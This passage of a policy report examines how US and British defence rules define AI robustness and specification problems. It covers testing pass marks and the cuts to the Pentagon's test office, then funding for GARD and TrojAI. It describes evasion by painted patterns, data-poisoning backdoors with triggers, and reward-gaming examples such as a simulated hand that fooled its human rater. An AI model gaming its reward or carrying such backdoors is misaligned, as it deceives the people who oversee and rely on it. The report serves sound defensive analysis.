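While the commission was writing its final report, three safety organisations sent it the Future of Life Institute's *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), dated 30 September. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley centre that works on making AI systems provably beneficial, co-signed it. The comments mentioned "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" only once, as the last of several possible causes of failure in complex systems such as power grids and nuclear command. Much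 of the rest concerned pandemics, climate change, arms races and diplomacy.

The comment advised testers to allow for unlikely failures with catastrophic results. That is sensible for nuclear command, but a wrong objective can cause trouble on every run, as it did with the boat. The comment also endorsed the Defense Innovation Board's proposal that each system have a "well-defined domain of use", which limits where a system operates but does not address its goal. The commission had published its passage on reward hacking and values two months earlier, so the comment did not introduce the idea. It also did not keep the idea in the chapter on justified confidence, where the commission used no term for it.

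In the more practical CSET primer of December 2021, Rudner and Toner suggested that officials ask what objective a system has and what perverse behaviour optimising it might encourage. Neither question requires mathematics, and the detector's engineers could probably have answered the second within minutes. Rudner and Toner thought policymakers should worry most about slow and subtle failures, because engineers usually catch obvious ones before release, while subtle ones may appear only after years of use or on a very large scale.

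CSET's *RFI Response* (March 2022), which cited the primer, advised the White House on revising the research plan. It called goal specification and alignment "strong prerequisites" for any project with a realistic chance of producing human-like AI. It made this point under Strategy 1, on long-term research. Under Strategy 4, on safety and security, it instead recommended work on realistic attacks, weaknesses in shared software, and standards for judging when a system is mature.

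The following year the White House listed "specification gaming" among long-term risks. CSET had placed the subject similarly, though there is no sign that this influenced the White House. Rudner and Toner had also written that specification problems were unlikely to do major harm in simple, narrow applications. Their own example of social media is evidence against this, because recommending videos is a narrow task and the harm came from the number of users.

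CSET gave good advice on specification elsewhere in its response, though it didn't use that term. Under Strategy 6, on measurement, it recommended using repair times and equipment availability to judge a program that predicts maintenance. A buyer learns more from these measures than from the accuracy of the predictions.

### Requirements, commander's intent and human judgement

A defender of the official documents could argue that military writers were already dealing with the problem under older names. The commission's appendix gives this argument some support. Horvitz and colleagues list "requirements ambiguity" among the faults of any software project. They wanted agencies to identify measures of mission success early in development and to build prototypes to check whether the requirements were right.

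Clear requirements can also be badly specified. "Maximise the number of detections" is unambiguous, but the training procedure adjusts the detector towards whatever earns the reward, which can include reporting trucks that aren't there. A human contractor who read the same requirement would probably see that the army did not want this, and would ask.

Commander's intent is a closer comparison. Officers explain the purpose of an order so that their subordinates can depart from its wording when circumstances change. This works because a sergeant shares enough background with the officer to guess what the officer would want. The detector lacks that background and has only its reward. Rudner and Toner describe a research method, inverse reward design, that tries to provide something similar. The system treats its written objective as one piece of evidence about what its designers want, and so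 acts more cautiously in unfamiliar situations. They add that the existing methods are hard to apply or too resource-intensive for many systems, and come without guarantees. The commission's passage on objectives does not mention commander's intent, so anyone who says the commission treated badly specified goals as a problem of commander's intent is inferring the connection.

Human judgement would catch the detector's 310 reports, but it is a weaker safeguard when each answer looks reasonable by itself. A promotion tool that favours people who resemble past generals might run for years before anyone compared its recommendations as a group. People can also reward the wrong behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was trained on human ratings to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person giving the ratings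 into thinking it was holding the object.

The defence is therefore fair for the appendix, where the commission named the problem and told agencies to document their objectives, but much less convincing for the 2018 strategy, which promised only fewer surprises.

### Official wording in 2025 and 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for breakthroughs in "interpretability, control, and robustness". In DeepMind's terms, that list covers assurance (interpretability and control) and robustness, but not specification. The 2023 research plan has had no successor, so the current edition still lists "specification gaming" as a long-term risk.

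The Pentagon's strategy memo of January 2026 refers to "imperfect alignment" without defining it, which is the closest any of the department's AI strategies has come to naming the problem of badly specified goals. The memo also creates its own specification problem, because it measures progress partly by how fast units deploy AI and how much they use it. A unit could raise its usage figures by opening a program every morning and ignoring the answers. The memo's other measure, the effect on missions, is harder to fake.

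The memo's 30-day deadline for supplying new models adds another risk. If the department gives a more capable model an old objective, the model may find a loophole that its predecessor missed, and a test that scores it on the same objective will record the result as an improvement.

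## What did the wording do to requirements and testing rules?

A promise of "robust" AI doesn't require anyone to do anything until a rule specifies who must test the system, for which failure, by what measure and to what pass mark, and what happens if the system falls short. The Pentagon has had a testing rule for autonomous weapons since 2012. Congress, two presidents and Britain's Ministry of Defence have since added others. Nearly all of these rules assign responsibility for testing, but hardly any set a pass mark.

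### Autonomous weapons: from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense promised that testing and training "will ensure" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Its replacement, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires only "sufficient confidence" that they will. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, called this "a softer requirement" in notes for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023).

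Requiring confidence in a system's behaviour is weaker than requiring tests to ensure it, but more realistic. No test can ensure how a trained model will behave on untried inputs, though an engineer can put a number on confidence. The directive leaves that number to a later document, requiring the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

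The 2023 text also added that adversaries will take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which is the beginning of a threat model. Painting a roof is plainly practicable. The program's testers have to decide whether an attack that needs a full copy of the detector is also practicable, which depends on whether the enemy has recovered a drone.

The directive requires the military services to use "robust AI", so that a weapon is "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". This clause groups failures in new settings, such as the desert, with deliberate attacks, such as the painted roof, but it mentions both, which the 2018 strategy did not. The glossary refers readers to the department's 2022 responsible AI pathway for a definition of "robust AI". The directive also requires proof that the AI "is robust according to design requirements". The program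 office writes those requirements, so it also sets the standard. If it writes "96% on held-out images", the invented vehicle detector would count as robust, even though it fails in the desert and misses nearly every painted truck.

Under the directive, the under secretary oversees "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of a weapon. For the AI, the under secretary and the department's chief AI office write testable requirements that implement the pathway and the five ethical principles, from which the department had dropped the word "robustness" in 2020. An engineer could therefore get a concrete requirement for the radio directly, but one for the classifier would have to be derived from words such as "governable".

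The definition of failure lists coding errors, enemy cyber-attacks, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" together. The 2012 version had a similar list, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. This breadth is right for a definition, since a strike on the wrong truck is equally serious whatever caused it, but it doesn't help a tester plan trials. The definition also covers a system that cannot perform "as intended or designed". A detector that over-reports because its training rewarded over-reporting works as designed but not as intended, so on a natural reading it has failed, even though the list of causes doesn't include bad objectives.

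The directive's strictest rules concern approval. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, intended surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. A move to the desert or a new kind of enemy paint could therefore require a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

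The directive exempts many systems from some or all of its rules. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so an army could fly the vehicle detector on a reconnaissance drone without following any of these rules. If the detector guided a missile towards a truck that an operator had chosen, the design and testing rules would apply but the senior review would not. The review applies when the weapon chooses its own targets, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal uses. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes.

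One testing requirement helps against distribution shift but could make poisoning easier. Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This is useful when an army moves to the desert and its drones encounter unfamiliar terrain. But an enemy can also supply new input data, for example by driving empty trucks past the drones for a month, and rapid retraining gives the army less time to notice.

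### Three requirements in place of "robust"

Suppose the detector's program office has to fill in the missing design requirements. If it wrote "The system shall be robust," testers would have nothing to measure. The table replaces that sentence with three requirements with invented figures.

| | Distribution shift | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions or attacker | Winter desert, same drones | Red team with a copy of the detector, 30 days and one square metre of roof to paint | Red team that may alter 1% of the training tiles before the supplier's checks |
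| Who tests | Army test unit, which keeps its pictures from the supplier | Red team independent of the supplier | Same red team, using the supplier's own cleaning and training procedure |
| Measure | Share of 1,000 vehicles found; false reports per 1,000 empty tiles | Share of trucks found with the most damaging pattern | Share of vehicles found with the red team's trigger |
| Pass mark | Above 90%, with 95% confidence; at most 50 false reports | At least 80% | At least 90% |
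| If it fails | Farmland use only, until retrained | No use without a second kind of sensor | New data controls, then retraining on audited data |

The detector would fail all three. It found 74% of vehicles in the desert, 8% of the painted trucks and, after the contractor's tampering, 1% of the vehicles with an orange square.

Without the limit on false reports, a detector could pass the desert test by reporting a vehicle on every tile. A detector must find about 916 of the 1,000 vehicles to give 95% confidence that its true detection rate is above 90%, because one with a true rate slightly below 90% could find 900 by luck.

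For evasion, the pass mark has to apply to the worst pattern and not to the average. Suppose that the red team tries ten patterns, and that the detector still finds 95% of trucks with nine of them but only 8% with the tenth. The average is

(9 × 95% + 8%) / 10 = 86.3%

which would pass. The enemy would use only the tenth pattern. The red team should also choose its pattern on one set of photographs and score it on another, or a pattern that was merely lucky may look devastating.

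The poisoning requirement tests the supplier's procedure, not the detector the army receives. A supplier could catch the tiles poisoned by the red team and still miss tiles poisoned by a cleverer contractor, so the army would also need records of where the tiles came from.

### What 300 clean trials can show

Statisticians have a standard way to turn a clean test record into a degree of confidence. Suppose that testers run 300 trials and the detector misses nothing. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of such a run would be

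(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A detector that misses 1% of vehicles has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of passing all 300 trials. If a detector does pass them all, the testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. To support a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 trials without a miss.

This holds only if the 300 inputs were drawn independently, and only for new inputs drawn in the same way. Three hundred pictures of one truck on one afternoon are closer to a single trial. If the pictures show 300 different trucks on summer farmland, they support a claim about summer farmland, but the detector could still miss a quarter of the vehicles in the desert.

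An attacker who adapts is a harder problem. Suppose that the testers paint 300 trucks with random patterns, and that one pattern in 10,000 defeats the detector. The chance that they come across such a pattern is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

The testers will probably see no misses and report a miss rate below 1%. An enemy with a copy of the detector can try 100,000 patterns on a computer, and is more than 99.99% likely to find one that the detector misses. The enemy then paints that pattern on every truck. The testers' figure was correct for patterns chosen at random, but the enemy chose this one because the detector misses it.

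Testing another 3,000 random patterns would not help much. Testers need a red team that searches as the enemy would. Even then, a failed search shows only that the team found nothing with the access and time it had, and can't be converted into a percentage.

Frequent updates add to the testing, because testers can't simply carry over the old model's record to a newly trained one. The Pentagon's deadline for new commercial models is 30 days. To support a failure rate below 0.1% for each release in that time, testers would have to run about 100 trials a day without a failure.

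### The manual for AI-enabled systems

The Pentagon's general testing rules long treated hostile action mainly as a cyber problem. Extracts from the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) require cybersecurity testing with representative users and surroundings, and list "cyber threats" among the things to include. The autonomous weapons directive requires the same checks for a weapon's software. A tester could follow these rules fully without checking whether a physical change, such as repainting a truck, would fool the system.

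In December 2024 the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), replaced much of this by issuing *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) and a set of supporting manuals. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), one of those manuals, covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems and comes much closer to the three requirements above than any of the strategies do.

The manual deals with distribution shift through the choice of test data. Developers and testers share one test set, which may come from the same population as the training data. Testers withhold a second, independent set from the developers. This set must represent operational use and include "out-of-distribution samples", examples unlike the training data, to show robustness to changing conditions. An army that followed the manual would test the detector on desert tiles that its developers had never seen.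 However, the manual sets no minimum share for such samples, so a lenient reader could accept a handful of desert tiles among thousands from farmland. It does suggest measuring how closely the test data match the real surroundings, and it requires testers to help detect drift promptly after fielding.

The manual puts attacks under live-fire testing, which in older programs meant shooting at a vehicle to see whether its crew would survive. For AI, these tests must include "data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". The manual thus gives testers separate duties for natural change and for attacks, as Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does for manufacturers. The rule on attacks is weaker for tests of the model by itself, outside the weapon, which "may include" its performance under adversarial attack.

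The glossary undermines part of the list, because a test team that followed it could meet two of the live-fire duties by using the product normally. It defines "extraction" as retrieving information from data "using AI techniques", which describes an ordinary use of AI. In this setting the word should mean stealing a model or its training data. It defines "interrogation" as questioning a system to get responses. Its definition of "evasion" is adequate, and its definition of data poisoning is better than the one in the White House's 2023 research plan, because it covers data used in training, validation or testing and leaves out the inputs of a finished model.

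The manual also refers to "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning", although its glossary calls poisoning a type of attack. If labelling mistakes, such as tired workers marking haystacks as vehicles, count as inadvertent poisoning, a team could audit the labels, record the poisoning requirement as met and never look for a backdoor.

The 2020 principle on reliability shaped the manual, which reproduces it in the glossary and requires every test strategy to show that it aligns with all five principles. The principle covers only "defined uses", which fits poorly with the rule on out-of-distribution samples. A supplier whose product has a narrow defined use could cite that wording to argue against testing in the desert.

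The manual contains no numerical pass mark. Training continues until the model reaches "the required performance metrics", which the program also sets. A bad result does not automatically stop a system either. Under one statute the manual cites, a major program may not go beyond low-rate production until Congress has DOT&E's report, but the report need not be favourable.

The manual's largest gap is its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It covers the vehicle detector in its original form, but would not cover the boat that circled a lagoon for points or the commercial language models that the Pentagon is now adopting.

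The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for testing during development, before the formal operational tests. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, and guidebooks explain how to do it. A year after the AI guidebook, the department issued a manual for cyber testing at the same stage, as Jamison reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026).

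### Frameworks, executive orders and statutes

Outside the Pentagon, the rules mostly call for processes and reports. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2021 directed NIST to write a framework for managing AI risk. NIST published the framework, which is voluntary, in January 2023. It has separate entries for "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" systems, and takes its definitions of reliability and robustness from an international standard. Organisations that use it are meant to measure these properties but decide for themselves how much risk to accept. In 2025 the AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would not affect the technical terms.

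President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the few companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. The order defined red teaming broadly, as a structured search for flaws that included harmful outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. Companies met the requirement by reporting their results, however bad they were. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The nearest successor is an order of 2 June 2026, which Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Such assessments concern what a model could do to others rather than whether the model fails.

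Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, went further for the government's own systems. A companion framework required defence and intelligence agencies to test high-impact uses of AI under realistic conditions and to stop using systems that did not meet its minimum practices, unless a senior official granted a waiver. Like the other documents, the framework set no numerical threshold, and it lasted less than two years.

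Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, an internal directive on dependable AI that turns the Ministry of Defence's five principles into duties for its staff. It makes named senior officers responsible and requires higher-level approval for riskier projects. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, cites version 1.1 (November 2024) for the standard of "appropriate human oversight" and notes that the ministry's earlier policy used the phrase "meaningful human control". A supplier would want to know whether the two phrases mean the same thing.

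Congress has generally preferred to order frameworks and committees. The act for fiscal 2026, signed on 18 December 2025 according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. It also creates a steering committee on advanced AI, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the act strongly emphasises "adversarial AI threats". The national security commission's report had a similar focus on attacks. Another section, summarised in AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, requires the Pentagon to report every waiver of Directive 3000.09 to Congress, with its reasons and expected length, but doesn't prevent waivers.

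### Better definitions in a memorandum about speed

In June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift from governance first to speed first, but it defines its terms better than the more cautious documents did. It defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions".

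Both definitions closely follow those in NIST's framework, so a presidential order on national security finally used the standard engineering meanings. The wording about conditions outside the intended ones goes beyond the framework's definition and corrects the weakness in the Pentagon's 2020 principle. A detector meant for farmland now also has to be tested in other conditions, such as desert, before anyone can call it robust.

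The memorandum still leaves open whether "a variety of circumstances" includes enemy action or only conditions such as weather. It also defines "steerability" as shaping a system to pursue "a given set of objectives", whether or not those objectives are suitable, so a detector that maximises the number of reports as instructed would count as steerable.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticise the memorandum for making assurance one of its four pillars without assigning it to an office or directing money to it. This is partly unfair, because the White House gave the secretary of war, the intelligence director and the head of NSA 120 days to submit standard test methods and a strategy for assurance. But it did not assign any office to check that a particular system had passed. The choice of NSA may also matter. Its 2025 guidance listed duplicates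 and bias under malicious data, and a security agency may well write better tests for attacks than for how systems perform in deserts.

The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in July, when Tan wrote *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), and there was no public sign of a new text by early December.

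| Rule | Who must test | Failures covered | Pass mark | If a system falls short | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Military services | Real-world conditions and attacks, together | "design requirements" | No approval to field, unless waived | Update overdue |
| Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Test agencies and live-fire teams | Shift and attacks, separately | Set by each program | An adverse report | Same text, much smaller test office |
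| NIST framework (2023) | Organisations that adopt it | Reliability, robustness and security | None | No penalty | Voluntary |
| Executive order (2023) | Developers of the largest models | Flaws found by red teams | None | Duty to report only | Revoked, January 2025 |
| NSM-25 (2024) | Defence and intelligence agencies | Poor performance in realistic use | None | Stop use, unless waived | Replaced, June 2026 |
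| JSP 936 (2024) | British defence project teams | Failures of reliability, robustness and security | Depends on assessed risk | Decision at a higher level | In use |
| Authorization act (fiscal 2026) | Pentagon, under a new framework | Emphasis on attacks | None | Waivers reported to Congress | In force |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | National security agencies | Reliability and robustness, defined separately | Left to new test methods | Not stated | In force |

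### The test office after May 2025

DOT&E lost most of its staff less than six months after it issued the department's most precise testing rule. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He projected savings of $300 million a year. The office later recovered to 45 posts.

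The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). DOT&E oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the 92 programs no longer overseen had finished testing or lost their funding, so the drop is not an exact measure of lost oversight. But the oversight list had held between 237 and 266 programs in each of the four previous years.

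Staffing recovered unevenly across the teams whose work bears on AI. The cyber assessment team had ten posts before the cuts, five just after and nine by January 2026. The land warfare team fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five. The cyber team would handle an intruder in the detector's network, but a painted truck in a field trial would more naturally fall to the land or air team. Defense News adds that the office abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, whose title comes closest to AI.

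Faster purchasing widens the gap. Directive 3000.09 requires testing whatever route a weapon takes through the purchasing system. One fast route, the "middle tier", had about 110 active efforts in February 2026, and DOT&E oversaw 15 of them. DOT&E staff warned GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that remaining staff also had to cover subjects they did not know well. GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

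### Methods, staff, secrecy and speed

The rules may have been weak because the wording was vague, or because nobody knew how to write better ones. In 2023, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied AI testing for the Air Force. The Air Force had asked them about "AI corruption", a phrase that covered both trouble in ordinary operations and malicious cyber attacks. They found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. They recommended testing continuously throughout a system's life and having a general or senior civilian champion that testing.

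*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that many researchers' testing methods are inadequate for Pentagon programs because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. The 2024 manual addresses this by telling testers to seek contracts that give them the training data and the trained parameters. CNAS (2025) raised a different problem, that technical scores may not reflect how well a system performs in operations.

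The shortage of methods justifies the missing figure on evasion, since researchers still treat resistance to attack as an open problem. It hardly justifies the lack of a figure on distribution shift. Armies have tested equipment in deserts for generations, and testing a requirement to find 90% of vehicles there takes only photographs and arithmetic. The wording probably did some harm here, because the drafters put real-world conditions and attacks into one clause on "robust AI", which tied a requirement they could have written in 2023 to one they could not. This is an inference, as no public record shows a program using the clause to avoid a desert trial.

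Staff shortages predated the cuts, and better wording would not have fixed them. An earlier GAO audit found that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, which made it hard to know how many AI testers it lacked. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported from another GAO audit that the office the department chose in 2022 to oversee responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

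Any conclusion is limited by secrecy, because individual programs may have strict numerical requirements in classified documents. Publishing a detector's exact weaknesses would help the enemy. The 2026 memorandum has a classified annex, and its test methods will be made public only "where appropriate". Secrecy justifies withholding the pass mark for a particular weapon, but it does not explain why a public directive doesn't require every program to have separate pass marks for distribution shift and adversarial attack.

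Since 2025, speed has probably mattered most. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Defense News, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This argument has some merit, because a soldier without a detector also runs a risk. Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers had to go, but they reply that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then stop using it. They also point out that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models.

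Speed also makes the legal form of a rule more important. The Barrier Removal Board can probably waive much of the 2024 manual, however well it is worded, but it cannot waive an act of Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill for fiscal 2027 that would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require testing and verification rules before the Pentagon builds prototypes of weapons with AI, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. It would allow a new command for robotic and autonomous systems and make its commander the main operational tester of those systems.

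## What did the wording do to research funding?

Broad wording does less harm in a research plan than in a testing rule, but it may still affect which failures receive research funding. Attacks on AI, one group of these failures, seem to have received almost none, judging by the best-known figure on the subject.

### "Less than one percent"

Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET and a former IARPA director, told an intelligence conference on 4 September 2019 that less than 1% of AI research and development money was going to AI security (C4ISRNET, 2019). He warned that the government might later spend billions of dollars adding security to finished AI systems, much as it was already doing for older computer systems.

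The article does not explain how the figure was calculated, whether the total was American or worldwide, whether it included private money, or what counted as security. In March 2021 NSCAI used the figure to support its complaint of "inadequate investment in research and development". The footnote reads "It has been estimated" and cites a copy of the article on CSET's website. The commission did not name Matheny, one of its own members, as the source of the remark.

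The figure may still be right. Matheny had run a research agency in the intelligence community and probably knew of spending that outsiders could not see. But nobody else can check the estimate or repeat it for a later year.

Matheny named three kinds of attack, and the government had already announced a research programme for each. DARPA's GARD dealt with adversarial examples, IARPA's TrojAI with trojans, and IARPA's SAILS with attacks on the privacy of training data, including model inversion. The 2019 White House research plan had presented all three as its response on AI security.

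### GARD

The name GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) uses "robustness" more precisely than most strategies do, because it specifies what a system should withstand. DARPA wrote in its first notice, on 24 January 2019, that the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic" about defences, according to MeriTalk. DARPA (2019) formally announced the programme on 6 February, using the example of an altered stop sign.

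Most existing defences worked only against the attack they were designed for. DARPA wanted defences against broad categories of attack, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and better tests. Its programme page, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, criticises "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security" and promises tests based on realistic scenarios. Gilmer and colleagues had made much the same criticism in 2018.

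The programme was small at first. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), which covers basic research, lists $6.1 million for fiscal 2019, which began in October 2018, and a request for $17.2 million for fiscal 2020. Individual teams received a few million dollars each. UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* reports that the University of Maryland won $3.1 million for work on deception attacks. I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020) reports that Intel and Georgia Tech led another team under a four-year contract.

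GARD's most visible results are tools. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a public testbed on which researchers can run the same attacks against different defences. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and covers evasion, poisoning, the copying of models and inference about training data. GARD also produced APRICOT, a data set for measuring how well physical patches fool object detectors in real scenes, which makes it the most useful of the three for engineers worried about painted truck roofs.

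The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, also followed the work. Its web page *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* (2022) summarised the GARD programme two and a half years before the office issued its manual on testing AI. GARD may have influenced the manual's tests for evasion and poisoning, but the web page is weak evidence of that.

By March 2024 the programme was ending. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the DARPA official Matt Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the programme for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Turek's description may be accurate, but it is not very reassuring, because NIST still considered the problem open a year later and the programme had not achieved the guarantee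 in its name.

### TrojAI and SAILS

TrojAI's final report was unusually frank. The programme's teams inspected finished models and mostly did not examine training data. Reese and colleagues explain that many organisations obtain models from outside suppliers and never see the data. An army that bought its vehicle detector would not see the data either.

The programme ran as a series of contests. Evaluators trained some clean models and some with backdoors, and the teams submitted software to tell them apart. The evaluators then tested this software on models the teams had not seen. The first contest, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later ones covered text, object detection, malware detection and, from April 2024, large language models.

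One of the main scores, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a detector finds a backdoored model more suspicious than a clean one:

AUC = P(s(backdoored) > s(clean))

Here s is the detector's suspicion score, and the two models are chosen at random. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

In the April 2024 contest, four teams' detectors scored 1. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models with weaker backdoors, each of which worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an enemy. If an orange square hid only half the trucks that carried it, an enemy with 50 trucks would get about 25 past the drones.

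Weak backdoors caused less trouble in an earlier contest on question answering, where the median loss of AUC was less than 0.05. The 12 language models are also a very small sample.

The evaluators also tested whether people could recognise a trigger that software had recovered from a model. This matters because a warning is more useful if soldiers know what to look for. In a competition with 100 survey participants, 92% recognised one tool's picture of a clownfish, but only 3% recognised its picture of an apple. Guessing among the eight options would have given about 12%. The tool's designers had built it mainly for triggers that look like stickers, such as the clownfish.

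Some of the most useful findings concerned accidental flaws rather than attacks. Clean models caused false alarms because they had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Similarly, if nearly all the vehicles in its training data stood in green fields, the vehicle detector might partly rely on the green and then do badly in the desert. Reese and colleagues report that some of their methods can help find and fix such flaws, so money for research on attacks also paid for some knowledge of accidental failures.

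Teams tuned the backdoor detectors to each contest, and the detectors often did worse on unfamiliar models, such as those from elsewhere or those trained with different settings. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team.

Reese and colleagues wrote that TrojAI seemed to be "ending too soon", although there were plans to continue the work in other DARPA and IARPA programmes. They listed advanced reasoning models, AI agents and models with more than seven billion parameters among the subjects they had covered only partly or not at all. The commercial models the Pentagon was buying by then belonged to those groups.

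SAILS attracted much less attention. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) mentioned an IARPA effort on the privacy of training data, probably SAILS, without naming it. Agencies can address part of the problem without a research programme. At the 2019 conference Matheny advised them to protect a trained model at the highest level of secrecy of any data used to train it. An army that had trained a detector on photographs of a secret prototype could immediately give the detector the same classification as the photographs.

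The costs of both IARPA programmes are hard to establish. TrojAI's final report covers its history, methods and results, but its account of the programme includes no budget, and the United States generally publishes only overall totals for its intelligence agencies.

### Money for unfamiliar conditions and badly specified goals

DARPA was already paying for work on natural changes in conditions when it announced GARD. Its companion budget document on applied research, *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), describes Assured Autonomy, a programme for machines that learn and must operate safely in "uncertain environments". The programme's researchers developed formal verification, simulated tests and assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. For 2020 they planned monitors to detect when the surroundings drift away from the training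 data. Such a monitor could warn an operator that the vehicle detector had entered a desert, where it had not been trained to work.

The table gives DARPA's figures in millions of dollars for Assured Autonomy, GARD and other programmes that bear on failures of machine learning.

| Programme | Main subject | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | Safety in uncertain conditions | 15.70 | 17.52 | 25.55 |
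| GARD | Attacks on models | – | 6.10 | 17.24 |
| Explainable AI | Reasons for a model's answers | 17.45 | 18.83 | 26.05 |
| Learning with Less Labels | Training on fewer labelled examples | – | 6.25 | 14.50 |
| Machine Common Sense | Sensible behaviour in unforeseen situations | – | 13.53 | 16.82 |
| Brandeis | Privacy of shared data | 17.00 | 18.87 | 6.52 |

Over the three years, Assured Autonomy accounts for $58.8 million and GARD for $23.3 million. A reader of the 2019 research plan, in which all the security programmes concerned attacks, might have expected GARD to be the larger. The comparison covers only DARPA programmes. Including TrojAI and SAILS would narrow the gap and might close it.

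Badly specified goals fared worse, as none of the eight programmes in DARPA's main project for applied AI research was chiefly about them. Assured Autonomy came close, because its researchers worked on ways to make a learning system obey safety constraints, but somebody still has to choose those constraints. A drone that detects vehicles could obey a rule against flying over hospitals and still report too many vehicles. Human-Machine Symbiosis included "human-aligned agent technologies" that learn to support individual operators in planning tasks. DARPA asked for $16.9 million for the whole programme in 2020.

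The largest increases went to new capabilities. DARPA's three new programmes in the applied AI project for 2020 would together cost $63.7 million, nearly four times the request for GARD. One would merge databases, another would speed up official approvals, and the third would interpret sequences of events. Only the approvals programme listed robustness among its challenges.

Congress added $40 million for "Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence" in 2019. DARPA's plans for $25 million of this covered interpreting events and applying AI to chemistry data, and did not mention robustness or security. Those uses fit the label, which was too broad to require research on failures.

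### What the budget headings hide

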